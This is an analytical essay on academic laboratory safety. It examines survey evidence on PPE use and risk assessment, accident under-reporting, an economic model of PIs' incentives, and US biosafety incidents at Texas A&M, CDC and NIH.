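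BioRAFT announced that 54% of all respondents did not always wear a lab coat, which seems inconsistent with the finding that 66% of US academics wore one consistently. The two analyses most likely counted different people. For instance, one may have left out those whose work does not require a coat. The 54% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people broke a rule.

The 18% in the bottom row almost certainly refers to academics who used an official risk-assessment form. Ménard and Trant present the row as the share of researchers who assessed risk at all, but Nature reported that more than half of US scientists said they assessed risk "informally", and about a quarter said they used their organisation's approved form. The table's three groups, weighted by size, average 22%, which is close to that quarter. Summaries of the paper disagree about the exact percentages, so this row is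 less reliable than the others. Almost two-thirds of British scientists used an approved form, partly because Britain's safety regulator requires it.

Ménard and Trant probably misread the training figures too. They report that 70% of academic researchers received safety training but that only 26% received it within 30 days of starting experiments. In the full survey, 68% said they were trained before they could begin experiments, and another 21% chose a separate answer, "within 30 days of starting". The 26% is probably the share of academics who chose that second answer, not the share who had been trained by the end of the first month. Most US researchers did get some training before they started. The more serious gap is that about a quarter had no training on the very hazardous materials and procedures their experiments required.

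UCLA's summary also links injuries to the behaviour of PIs. Among junior academics whose PI did not actively support safety, 72% reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PI checked that people worked safely. These percentages can hardly apply to all junior researchers, because even 36% is higher than the 30% of all respondents who had witnessed any major injury. They may describe only people who had already reported an injury. Schröder herself called the relationship "not necessarily causal". The same person also supplied both answers, so someone who had just seen a bad accident may have judged the PI more harshly.

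A much stronger claim, that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one, is not good evidence because its source can't be traced. Lab Manager quotes the figure from a letter by research executives at Dow Chemical, Corning and DuPont, who attributed it to OSHA statistics. Ménard and Trant could find no sign that OSHA had ever compiled its reports of academic accidents, and many public universities fall outside its rules.

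### Later surveys

Surveys since 2012 have been smaller, and most cover only one or a few universities. Ayi and Hon surveyed 56 people in chemistry and biology laboratories at a Canadian university for a pilot study published in 2018. As Ménard and Trant summarise it, 88% said safety was a high priority in their laboratory, but only 40% always wore PPE while working. About 15 people (27%) never did any kind of risk assessment before an experiment. This figure measures neglect more directly than Schröder's 18%, but the sample was tiny.

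For *Accident experiences and reporting practices in Canadian chemistry and biochemistry labs*, Flynn, Ménard and colleagues (2021) surveyed 104 students and postdocs, of whom 56.7% had been in an accident. Most of those people were wearing several kinds of PPE when it happened, but each item, such as goggles or gloves, was worn by fewer than half of them. The PPE figures describe people at the moment of an accident, who may not be typical of researchers on an ordinary day. The 56.7% is also uncertain because respondents volunteered, and people who have had an accident may be more willing to answer questions about one.

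PIs report better safety practices. For *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*, Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022) sent a questionnaire to about 150 PIs at five US universities in 2019 and 2020. Only 31 replied. About 90% of them had SOPs for potentially hazardous work, and about 70% used a standard safety review for new or modified apparatus. Ezenwa and colleagues point out that the PIs who replied may care more about safety than those who did not.

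The most recent of these surveys, *From Survey to Action* (2026), covers 245 laboratory workers at one large US university. About 85% said their laboratory used SOPs, and 68% said it documented near misses. Although 52% described their laboratory's work as moderate or high risk, 96% called their laboratory safe. *From Survey to Action* tentatively interprets this as a sign that people have grown used to danger. That may be so, but the two answers are compatible, because a laboratory that does risky work, such as handling carcinogens, may still be safe if it has good barriers. Faculty made up 40% of the sample and were more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe.

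Leung surveyed research students and technical staff at two Hong Kong universities, and 79% considered their laboratory safe. *Risk assessment of safety level in university laboratories* (2023) reports a survey of graduate students at 60 universities in mainland China. Their answers pointed to too little training and weak management. The paper also gives a 65.2% probability that a laboratory is in an "unsafe state", but that figure comes from a model that combines students' answers with expert judgement, not from inspections.

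An Italian survey, *Chemical risk and safety awareness, perception, and practices among research laboratories workers*, had an unusually high response rate of 81.7%. Of its 237 respondents, 54.4% felt very exposed to chemical risk. The question differs from those in the US surveys, but the result suggests that surveys with low response rates may miss people who are worried. In Nigeria, a survey of 426 science students found that 57% had good safety knowledge and 46% said they consistently followed protective measures, according to Labcompare's *Lab Exposure, Poor Diet Linked to Health Symptoms in Young Scientists*.

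None of these surveys repeated the 2012 questions with a comparable sample, so they don't show whether researchers wear goggles more often than they used to. Large majorities still say that safety matters or that their laboratory is safe, but far fewer say that they take a given precaution every time. In the 2022 and 2026 surveys, the high percentages are mostly for whether a laboratory has a procedure, a training course or a review process. The low ones are for what individuals do at the bench, which may not change when a laboratory improves its procedures, training or reviews.

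### Accidents that nobody reports

Ménard and Trant write that in studies of under-reporting, 25–38% of laboratory personnel had not reported an accident or injury to their supervisor. The studies they cite include an analysis of injury records at Iowa State University, a survey of undergraduates in chemistry courses, and a study of job insecurity that does not appear to concern laboratories. The range is therefore a weak guide to research laboratories.

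Watson reported that 26% of junior researchers in the 2012 survey had suffered an injury they did not report to their supervisor or PI, and 11% had done so more than once. These are shares of all junior researchers, including those who were never injured. If junior researchers were injured about as often as everyone else in the survey, more than half of those injured left at least one injury unreported. Junior researchers were even less willing to report other people. Some 48% had seen a colleague break a safety rule and not reported it, while 23% had reported it.

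Flynn and colleagues asked why people did not report accidents. Some thought the accident was not severe enough to report, blamed themselves or worried about what others would think. Others did not know that they had to report it, or how. But most people in that survey did report, 69.6% told more than one person, and 81.2% were at least somewhat satisfied with their decision.

All these figures depend on people remembering their accidents, and none of them gives the share of accidents that go unreported. Measuring that share requires comparing two sources. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaires with official accident reports at a Brazilian research institute. The workers described 29 accidents, 13 of which (44.8%) had no official report. The same method would work in chemistry, but the percentage may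 not apply there because the numbers are small and the injuries included bites and headbutts from horses.

### Do the answers match behaviour?

Ménard and Trant mainly criticise the field for relying on self-reports. Researchers know they are supposed to wear PPE, so some will exaggerate how often they do, deliberately or not. This tendency, called social desirability bias, suggests that actual use of coats and goggles is lower than reported. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to look good, but people can still misjudge their own habits.

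Watching researchers work, or examining what they leave behind, can show whether they take precautions. UCLA observed behaviour through unannounced inspections. The thesis *The current state of safety within the wet laboratories* combined a survey with an inspection and an inventory of hazardous substances at a medium-sized Canadian university, and found several safety deficiencies.

In a study that Ménard and Trant describe, Grabowski and Goode searched chemistry articles for 11 compounds known to be dangerous, including the tert-butyllithium that burned Sangji. They found 107 mentions, but only one article included a warning. Of the 726 journals they identified, 8% required authors to mention safety. In 2017 the American Chemical Society began requiring warnings in its journals, but only "as appropriate".

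Many studies measure safety climate, which is what members of an organisation believe about how much safety matters there. Researchers typically ask people how far they agree that, for example, their supervisor takes safety seriously, and convert the answers into a score. These scores are easy to collect and to compare from year to year, but they are useful for preventing accidents only if laboratories with higher scores also have fewer injuries, or at least fewer violations. Ménard and Trant found that researchers had not validated the scores against objective measures like these, and knew of no study that correlated safety attitudes with safety practices. Schröder's comparison of PIs comes close, but it relates two sets of answers from the same people.

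Without that check, a rising score may not mean that researchers are working more safely. A university could raise its score with a campaign that convinces everyone it cares about safety, while students still work without goggles and injuries don't fall.

### Why accident counts can mislead

Injury counts would be the obvious check on these findings, but Ménard and Trant could find no organisation that had compiled the annual number of academic laboratory accidents. They are right about the United States and Canada but overlook South Korea, where institutions must report ordinary laboratory accidents to the science ministry within a month and serious ones immediately, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *80% of Laboratory Accidents Occur at Universities* reports that the ministry counted 232 accidents, three of them serious, at 117 institutions in 2019.

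In China, by contrast, researchers have had to search public records. One team found 110 university laboratory accidents between 2001 and 2018, with 10 deaths, according to Caixin Global's *Most University Lab Accidents in China Caused by Human Error, Study Finds* (2022). Another study, *Characteristics and statistical analysis of university accidents in China*, found only ten accidents from 2017 to 2021. South Korea recorded more than twice as many laboratory accidents in one year as the first team found for China's universities in 18 years. South Korea's count includes company laboratories, but that can't plausibly explain the difference. The first team's records show one death for every 11 accidents, which suggests that accidents in China become public mainly when they are severe.

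Even when reporting is compulsory, the number of recorded accidents depends on how diligently people report them. South Korea recorded 140 laboratory accidents in 2018, according to *Fire Safety Knowledge of Firefighting Equipment among Local and Foreign University Students*, so the 2019 figure was about two-thirds higher. Laboratories may have become more dangerous, or more institutions may have obeyed the reporting rule. Hyundai Motor's research centre accounted for 200 of the 393 accidents that Asia Business Daily attributes to corporate research centres. The centre may be unusually large or dangerous, or its staff may report accidents more honestly than others do.

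The number of reported accidents is the number that happen multiplied by the share that people report. A good safety programme should reduce the first and raise the second, and the two effects pull the count in opposite directions. Suppose a university has 100 accidents a year, 10 of them serious. Everyone reports the serious ones, but people report only 20 of the 90 minor ones. The university then improves its precautions and makes reporting easier:

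| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that happen | 100 | 60 |
| Serious accidents, all reported | 10 | 6 |
| Minor accidents reported | 20 of 90 | 36 of 54 |
| Total reported | 30 | 42 |

Reported accidents have risen by 40%, even though actual accidents have fallen by 40%. A university president who saw only the reported figure would conclude that the programme had failed. If the president then pressed departments to lower that figure, the easiest way for them to comply would be to stop reporting accidents.

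Serious injuries are a better guide because they are hard to hide, and in this example they fall in proportion to the true total. But they are rare, and a department that has one every five years would need decades of records to tell an improvement from luck.

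## Why do researchers who value safety skip precautions?

Most of the evidence suggests that researchers skip precautions mainly because of factors such as how universities reward PIs and how rarely anyone sees a serious accident. Some researchers may not know about the precautions, but if that were the main reason, universities could fix the problem with better training and clearer guidance.

### Do researchers lack information?

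Researchers often don't use the safety guidance available to them. Ménard and Trant cite a 2018 survey by McEwen, Stuart and colleagues on chemical safety information in universities. Half of the respondents did not search for or use safety information when they developed an experimental procedure, yet 80% thought the available information was adequate for assessing risk.

*Preliminary Results of the Chemical Safety Information and Education Survey* (2017), by Ellen Sweet, one of McEwen's co-authors, reports the answers of 283 chemists. On each of six safety topics, including how to identify process hazards, at most 7% said they didn't know much. Some used common sense to judge whether safety information was valid, and some did not judge it at all. One relied on a research adviser to warn of any hazards. 53% had little concern about chemicals of unknown toxicity. Missing information can't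 explain that answer, because they were told in the question that the toxicity was unknown.

Some complaints support the explanation that researchers lack good information about hazards. One chemist in Sweet's survey called safety data sheets, the documents in which suppliers describe a chemical's hazards, "very cryptic". Their advice on very common chemicals seemed so extreme that the chemist also doubted their advice on rarer ones, a problem that more warnings would make worse.

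In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) tested whether biologists live up to their own standards. They surveyed 127 life scientists at one US university and asked some of them how often they considered the risk of a laboratory accident, and how often a typical scientist in their field should. Only 4 of 19 students, postdocs and staff met the standard they had set, as did 3 of 6 faculty members. Yet 70% of participants said they had received training on laboratory accidents. The groups are tiny, and people who do harmless work may reasonably think about accidents less often than a typical scientist should. Still, most people in the two groups knew about the risk and thought it deserved more attention than they gave it.

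Ignorance contributed to the chemistry accidents, since the Texas Tech students did not know about the strict limit on batch size. But written guidance was not enough at UCLA, where the postdoc who probably trained Sangji may never have read the supplier's bulletin. Researchers seem to lack facts about their own experiment more often than general safety advice, since almost all of them must know that goggles protect the eyes.

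### Rewards for output

Universities reward research far more than safety. The National Research Council found that universities often give priority to funding and publications when they decide on promotion, salary and laboratory space. Students have similar incentives, because those who produce results faster can graduate sooner. One student told the Council that "time is thesis". Ménard and Trant knew of no principal investigator who had lost a job or a grant over a poor safety record.

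Three economists, Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, describe the PI's choice with a simple model. The PI divides effort between research, r, and safety, s, and gains

r − δ(1 − s)

The first term is the reward for research, and the second is the expected loss from accidents. The laboratory's remaining risk is 1 − s, and δ (delta) is how much that risk matters to the PI, who may fear a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, or may not want anyone to get hurt. Galasso and colleagues assume that δ is between 0 and 1, so a unit of safety is worth less to the PI than a unit of research.

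Effort also has a cost:

s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The final term depends on ρ (rho), which measures how much safety makes research harder. It is positive if training and paperwork take time away from experiments, and negative if safety helps research overall, for example by preventing interruptions or attracting students.

The PI picks the r and s that give the largest gain after subtracting the cost. At that point, a little more of either kind of effort adds exactly as much cost as benefit. For research this means 1 = r + ρs, and for safety it means δ = s + ρr. Rearranging the first equation gives r = 1 − ρs. Substituting that into the second gives s = δ − ρ + ρ²s, and therefore

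s = (δ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²)

r = (1 − ρδ)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose that ρ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration:

| PI's perceived cost of accidents (δ) | Safety effort (s) | Research effort (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

Raising δ from 0.4 to 0.7 quadruples safety effort and cuts research effort by about a tenth.

The top row shows how a PI can value safety and still do nothing about it. A PI who makes no safety effort puts in one full unit of research. From there, the first small amount of safety effort brings a benefit of δ per unit but makes the research harder by ρ per unit, so it isn't worthwhile if δ is no larger than ρ. A PI with a δ of 0.25 would prefer a safer laboratory, and would say so in a survey, but would put no effort into making it safer. Raising that PI's δ to 0.28 would still lead to no safety effort.

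Galasso and colleagues also use the model to compare policies. An enforced minimum standard works even on a PI who would otherwise do nothing about safety. For a PI who already makes some effort, raising δ has a slightly larger effect than raising the minimum by the same amount, if ρ is positive. The PI responds by putting more effort into safety and less into research, and further safety effort is then less of a burden because there is less research for it to disrupt. Making safety less burdensome, for example by simplifying forms, works best when safety helps research. Galasso and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons, because the model leaves out what each policy costs.

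The model's weak point is ρ. When Galasso and colleagues studied publications from the University of California, they could not reject the possibility that ρ is zero. If it is, s equals δ, and a PI with any concern for safety will make some effort. The model can then explain complete neglect only if PIs believe that precautions reduce their research output, which may not be true. In a survey cited by Ménard and Trant, 15% of researchers believed that safety regulations interfered with productivity and 23% believed they impeded discovery, but most reported neither belief.

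Rewards also explain some omissions better than others. Reviewing a student's procedure takes a PI's time, but putting on goggles takes a few seconds. Students rather than PIs do most of the hazardous work, and the risk of injury gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. Companies also want results, yet their researchers report wearing goggles more consistently than academic researchers do. Most participants in the survey by Greene and colleagues thought career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or had no effect.

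### Too few accidents to learn from

Carelessness leads to serious accidents too rarely for researchers to learn caution from experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful research group has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless group has a 1 in 100 chance.

| | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident each year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
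| Chance of ten years without one | 95% | 90% |

A PI who at first thinks the group is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees ten years without an accident, should be only about 51% confident that it is careful. Reaching 75% confidence would take more than 200 accident-free years. A student who stays for five years learns even less. The PI would learn much more from an accident, but only after someone had been hurt. If one happened in the first year, the PI should be about 67% confident that the group is careless.

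Dennis Hendershot, whom Ménard and Trant quote, made the same point about the chemical industry. One person's few thousand hours of work reveal almost nothing about a danger that causes a few deaths in hundreds of millions of hours. AIChE's article on the University of Virginia adds that academic experiments are small and intermittent, so some institutions may never have a serious accident or feel a need to review their precautions. The university's chemical engineering department had no major accident in the 30 years after it started its safety programme, but still concluded that the programme had become out of date.

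When accidents are rare, the incentive to be careful can also weaken. In an extension of their model, Galasso and colleagues treat δ as the probability of an accident multiplied by the PI's loss if one happens. If several years without an accident convince the PI in the earlier example, whose δ was 0.4, that accidents are half as likely as they had assumed, δ falls to 0.2. That is below ρ, so safety effort falls from 0.11 to zero, although the real danger has not changed.

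Minor accidents are common, which complicates this explanation. Two-thirds of the chemists in Sweet's survey had been involved in a laboratory accident, and 83% had witnessed one. These chemists had some feedback, but a chemist learns little about how to store hydrogen from cutting a finger.

Serious accidents are rare in any one company laboratory too, so rarity alone can't explain why universities do worse. A large organisation can combine the experience of many laboratories. With the illustrative risks above, a university with 200 careful groups would expect about ten serious accidents in a decade, and one with 200 careless groups about twenty. Counting near misses as well would reveal the difference sooner, but many people don't report them.

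### Normalisation of deviance

Repeating a risky practice without harm can also make people regard it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how departures from safety protocols and other norms become ingrained in an organisation through this process.

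Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-ring seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets for years before a seal failed in 1986 and destroyed Challenger. Insulating foam had also been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why neither problem alarmed engineers enough to stop flights. Some warnings were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the damage did not threaten the flight.

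Similar warnings preceded the chemistry accidents. At UCLA, Hurley's syringe plungers stuck often enough to seem routine. In Hawaii, the PI apparently treated the first, small explosion as a fault in one vessel.

NASA's engineers took their evidence through a formal four-level review before each launch, while the researchers at Texas Tech and Hawaii had no comparable review. Following all the rules made the engineers more confident that they had done everything possible. Vaughan also notes that NASA did stop flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. In the laboratories, no rule covered what some of the researchers were doing, so they were not drifting away from one.

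Survey evidence that researchers gradually get used to danger is weak. *From Survey to Action* found no significant link between calling a laboratory safe and years of experience, hours worked there or training completed. If anything, people with more experience were less likely to describe their work as low risk, although that trend could easily be chance. Only ten people called their laboratory unsafe, so the survey was unlikely to detect a link even if one existed. Newcomers may also adopt their laboratory's idea of what is normal within weeks, in which case years of experience would make little difference.

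### The autonomy of principal investigators

A PI's independence makes it harder for outsiders to correct bad habits. The National Research Council describes research groups as "fiefdoms". The CSB used the same word about Texas Tech, where PIs control their own research and don't interfere in each other's. Some PIs see outside inspections as an obstacle to research and a violation of their academic freedom.

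Students are badly placed to object because they depend on the PI for their degree and often their pay. The National Research Council found that they may avoid asking about safety because they worry about what their adviser will think of them.

PIs sometimes have reasonable grounds for resisting safety rules. The rules may come from people with no experience in the field, or cover so many kinds of work that they fit none of them well. The National Research Council observes that researchers respond poorly when the only reason given for a rule is that "it's the law". Researchers may also think a rule is meant to protect the university from lawsuits rather than to protect them from injury.

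It is unclear how common this resistance is, because the Council based its description of fiefdoms on experience and anecdotes. In *From Survey to Action*, 85% of the faculty who knew about safety audits found them helpful, compared with 97% of staff. Critics complained that the audits were adversarial and inconsistent, or that checklists included building problems that researchers could not fix. Some people wanted surprise audits, which someone protecting a fiefdom would be unlikely to request. But these answers come from one university, and PIs who dislike safety programmes may have been less likely to respond.

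PIs can also use their autonomy to run stricter laboratories than the university requires, so autonomy doesn't explain why a PI would be careless.

### Training by apprenticeship

Students learn much of what they know about safety from the people working beside them. If those people have bad habits, students may mistake the habits for good technique. The National Research Council warns that researchers may not realise a process is dangerous if they have used it before without incident. Faculty may also assume that new students have adequate training.

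Attitudes pass down in the same way. Ménard and Trant retell a story from the 1840s in which the chemist Justus von Liebig told his student August Kekulé that he would have to ruin his health to become a chemist. Ménard and Trant think many chemists still regard injuries as part of the job.

Turnover makes it harder to correct these habits or keep good ones. Students and postdocs often leave just as they become experienced enough to teach others, and faculty leave too. According to AIChE, the University of Virginia's department gradually stopped updating its safety programme as the professors who supported it retired or moved away.

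Few researchers have studied this kind of training directly. Ménard and Trant found no studies of how PIs train their groups or were trained themselves. In *From Survey to Action*, 81% of graduate students said they were offered training specific to their laboratory when they started, so most did not have to learn everything by watching. The training most often came from a faculty member, so its quality may depend on what that person knows.

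The same survey gives a reason to doubt that turnover is the main problem. If it were, staff, who typically stay longer, should have reported better practices, but only 69% of them said their laboratory used SOPs, compared with 91% of graduate students. The comparison is rough, because the survey included only about 40 staff and they may have worked in different kinds of laboratories from the students. Apprenticeship is also hard to replace. A written procedure can give the right needle length, but a chemist still has to practise the transfer with someone who knows how to do it.

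### Safety staff without authority

EHS staff are supposed to notice bad habits that researchers no longer see, but they may get used to those habits themselves if they can't make anyone change. The Cal/OSHA report, as Galasso and colleagues quote it, said that UCLA's EHS office regarded missing lab coats and other PPE "as part of the culture".

NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before the loss of Challenger, because the agency they were checking controlled their funding and authority. NASA cut their numbers even as it flew more often, and they couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally. Vaughan calls the result "structural secrecy". The people responsible for oversight relied on the engineers to tell them how serious the damage was, although nobody was hiding it. Hawaii's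 inspector, who never learned what was in the tank, had much the same problem.

More authority would not have helped an inspector who did not recognise the danger, and it can encourage people to hide problems. The National Research Council warns that managers who feel threatened by regulations try to avoid trouble instead of looking for improvements. They may also treat the minimum standard as the goal.

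NASA's response to the Challenger accident shows how a reform can leave safety staff without power. The presidential commission that investigated it called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. These organisations still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan reports that the investigators of the Columbia accident found this arrangement still in place 17 years later.

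## Is biological containment better observed than chemical safety?

Biologists work in the same universities as chemists, under similar principal investigators and for similar rewards. But people outside the research group have more control over biologists' riskiest experiments than over chemists'. If that control makes researchers more careful, biologists should have the better record.

### How approval became a condition of research

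In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the new technique of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had already voluntarily postponed some experiments because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead if researchers matched their containment to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

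The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into its Guidelines the following year. NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its awards; they are not a law. An institution that takes NIH money and works with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must set up an institutional biosafety committee and register it with NIH. The committee must approve the riskier experiments before they begin, and it can't delegate that decision to one of its members. It also needs NIH's permission to lower a project's containment level. The institution must report significant accidents within 30 days, and the more serious exposures immediately.

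An unmodified pathogen can fall outside the Guidelines. The most dangerous ones come under a separate programme for "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. Its regulations took effect in 1997. According to a 2007 summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture and describe its planned work. The FBI assesses everyone who will have access, and government inspectors may visit before the laboratory gets its certificate.

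A chemist can usually start a new reaction without asking anyone outside the research group. OSHA's Laboratory Standard lets each employer decide which operations need prior approval, and the students at Texas Tech didn't need approval to make their oversized batch of explosive.

Oversight in biology has large gaps too. GAO counted 1,356 level 3 laboratories registered for select agents, but nobody knew how many others existed. None of the twelve federal agencies it surveyed was responsible for tracking them.

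### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment on Brucella, a select agent that causes a flu-like illness and sometimes infects the heart or nervous system. Her colleagues wanted her there because she knew how to operate a piece of equipment. She had a doctorate and had directed a level 2 laboratory for five years, but she normally worked with tuberculosis and was neither authorised nor trained to work with Brucella. Her protective glasses were adequate for tuberculosis but did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded that Brucella got into her eyes while she was cleaning up.

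She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor thought she had flu. She remembered the experiment only after a specialist found an unknown microbe in her blood. A state laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April, just over nine weeks after the exposure. The university should have told CDC immediately and did not. In November GAO's staff visited and asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were in the room, but none mentioned it.

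A watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, exposed the infection by requesting the university's records, and the university then reported it in April 2007. CDC inspectors arrived within days and stopped all work with Brucella, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). On 30 June, CDC extended the ban to every select agent. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reported that an 18-person team later found experiments that CDC had never approved, at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents, and three missing vials. University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. That might explain why they didn't report that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, but not why they delayed reporting the Brucella infection, which was a confirmed illness.

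GAO criticised CDC for missing the infection during a routine inspection. This seems unfair. GAO dates the inspection to 22 February in one passage and to April in another, but gives more detail with the earlier date. If the February date is right, the researcher was not yet ill and the inspectors could not have known. GAO's criticism that oversight relied mostly on laboratories policing themselves is more convincing, and GAO was still making a similar point in 2009.

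The penalty was much heavier than any that followed the chemistry accidents. The university paid $1 million, which its new president had proposed in the hope of restarting the research sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). That was more than thirty times UCLA's fine after Sangji's death. The ban probably mattered more than the money, since it had halted the university's biodefence research for more than seven months.

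### Three failures in federal laboratories

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. A scientist prepared samples of anthrax in a level 3 laboratory and, believing the bacteria were dead, moved them to level 2 laboratories, where people work with less protection. CDC (2014) concluded in an internal review that the main cause was the lack of a written study plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. The scientist had borrowed a procedure from colleagues who used it on a different bacterium, and assumed it would work on anthrax. The supervisor had asked for a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough for a pilot study.

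CDC discovered the mistake only by luck. The scientist checked the test plates after a day, saw nothing growing and meant to sterilise and discard them, but had trouble opening the steriliser door. The plates went back into the incubator for another week, and then a colleague noticed anthrax growing on one of them.

In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to Congress, then CDC director Frieden said that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 employees and later told about half of them to stop. Nobody became ill. Later tests suggested that the samples sent to the other laboratories were probably harmless, because they had been treated for much longer than the plates.

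The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006. It responded by requiring its principal investigator to sign for any transfer of DNA from select agents. In 2014 the scientist was transferring proteins, so the rule did not clearly apply. Frieden conceded that CDC had corrected individual incidents over the years without dealing with the wider pattern.

While CDC was finishing its anthrax report, its leaders learned of another failure. In January, a scientist in its influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that can kill people. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructs what happened, although investigators had no written notes of the experiment. The scientist said they had handled the viruses one after the other and cleaned the workspace in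 between, which takes at least 90 minutes. Electronic door-lock records showed that the work took at most 51 minutes, including a shower on the way out. The scientist admitted hurrying to get to a noon meeting, and the whole division was under pressure to produce data for the World Health Organization. The team had no approved procedure of its own for the task.

CDC sent the contaminated virus to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, which discovered the H5N1 after its chickens died unexpectedly. The laboratory told the CDC team on 23 May. The team's leader confirmed the result that day but did not tell anyone higher up, reasoning that the virus had never left proper containment. Both laboratories had in fact handled it under enhanced level 3 conditions, so nobody was in danger. But CDC's senior leaders did not find out for 47 days, and a second CDC team worked for a month without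 knowing what was in its samples.

The third failure came to light on 1 July 2014, when a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a cold room on the NIH campus before his laboratory moved. He had used the room since 1992. In it he found 12 cardboard boxes holding 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox. The labels suggested that the vials were filled between 1946 and 1964. FDA (2016) found that several laboratories shared the room and no one person was responsible for its contents.

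FDA had missed two earlier chances to look for the vials. It made no complete inventory in 1980, when the World Health Organization was gathering the remaining smallpox virus into official stores after the disease's eradication, or in 2003, when the government introduced new controls on select agents. An NIH-appointed panel criticised NIH for the same omissions. Bernard reported in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* that neither the panel nor earlier investigators could establish who had owned the vials. After the discovery, an FDA official carried the boxes by hand to a safety office in another building, without the packaging that CDC's guidance called for.

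| Incident | Barrier that failed | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M infection | Authorisation, training and reporting | A records request by an outside group | 14 months from exposure to report |
| Anthrax at CDC | Review of the experiment, and proof that the bacteria were dead | Test plates kept by accident | About a week |
| H5N1 at CDC | Keeping two viruses apart, then internal reporting | Dead chickens at the receiving laboratory | Four months, then 47 days to reach CDC's leaders |
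| Smallpox on the NIH campus | Inventory | An office move | 34 years after the first missed inventory |

Routine inspections did not uncover any of these failures, but they may still be useful, because problems that inspectors catch early rarely become famous incidents. Inspectors can only examine what is in front of them, and these failures involved an undisclosed illness, an hour of rushed work and a box that everyone assumed belonged to someone else. In the CDC reports, unlike the chemistry investigations, the agency was investigating itself, which is a weakness. Its conclusions are still unflattering, and Department of Agriculture inspectors investigated both CDC incidents separately.

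### Why infection counts don't settle the question

An infection rate for biology laboratories would be better evidence than a few investigations. To calculate one, researchers would need the number of people infected and the number at risk. With no complete list of high-containment laboratories, they could not count the people at risk even for the most dangerous work.

Laboratory infections are also hard to count. A chemical burn is obvious at once, but an infection may take weeks to appear and can look like flu, and people often cannot say which event infected them. About half of those who catch Q fever never show signs of illness, so Texas A&M tested its workers' blood for antibodies. When CDC found high levels in several workers' records, the university first reported them as possible exposures. It then noticed that one worker had previously worked at a clinical laboratory in China where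 the bacterium was present, and decided to report only people who developed symptoms. CDC officials thought it unwise to wait for symptoms. The number of exposures at Texas A&M therefore depended on whether people without symptoms were counted.

According to GAO, institutions also have reasons not to report, including bad publicity and the fear that a funder will suspend the research or refuse future grants. GAO adds that people generally blame infected workers for their infections, which discourages them from speaking up. Comparing the two fields by their reported injuries would therefore be misleading, because chemists and biologists fail to notice and fail to report different things.

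Evidence about everyday behaviour is no stronger. In the small survey by Greene and colleagues, most biologists fell short of their own standard for thinking about accidents, but chemists were not asked the same question.

### Re-inspection rates at UCLA

UCLA offers a rare direct comparison because its EHS office uses the same checklist to inspect general laboratory safety, radiation safety and biosafety. Inspectors return after 48 hours if they find a serious problem, such as flammable chemicals in the wrong place, and after 30 days for lesser ones, such as missing paperwork. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) reports how often each kind of inspection led to a return visit between 2010 and 2012.

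| | General safety | Radiation | Biosafety (2012 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after 48 hours | 38%, falling to 27% | Below 5% | "Low", with no figure |
| Return after 30 days | About 85–95% | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Usual schedule | Every year, or twice a year for the highest hazards | Follows federal requirements | When a laboratory opens, then every three years |

Gibson and colleagues interpret the lower rates as signs of a well-established safety culture in radiation work and a stable one in biosafety. The gap between general safety and radiation is too wide to be due to chance, and it is widest for serious problems.

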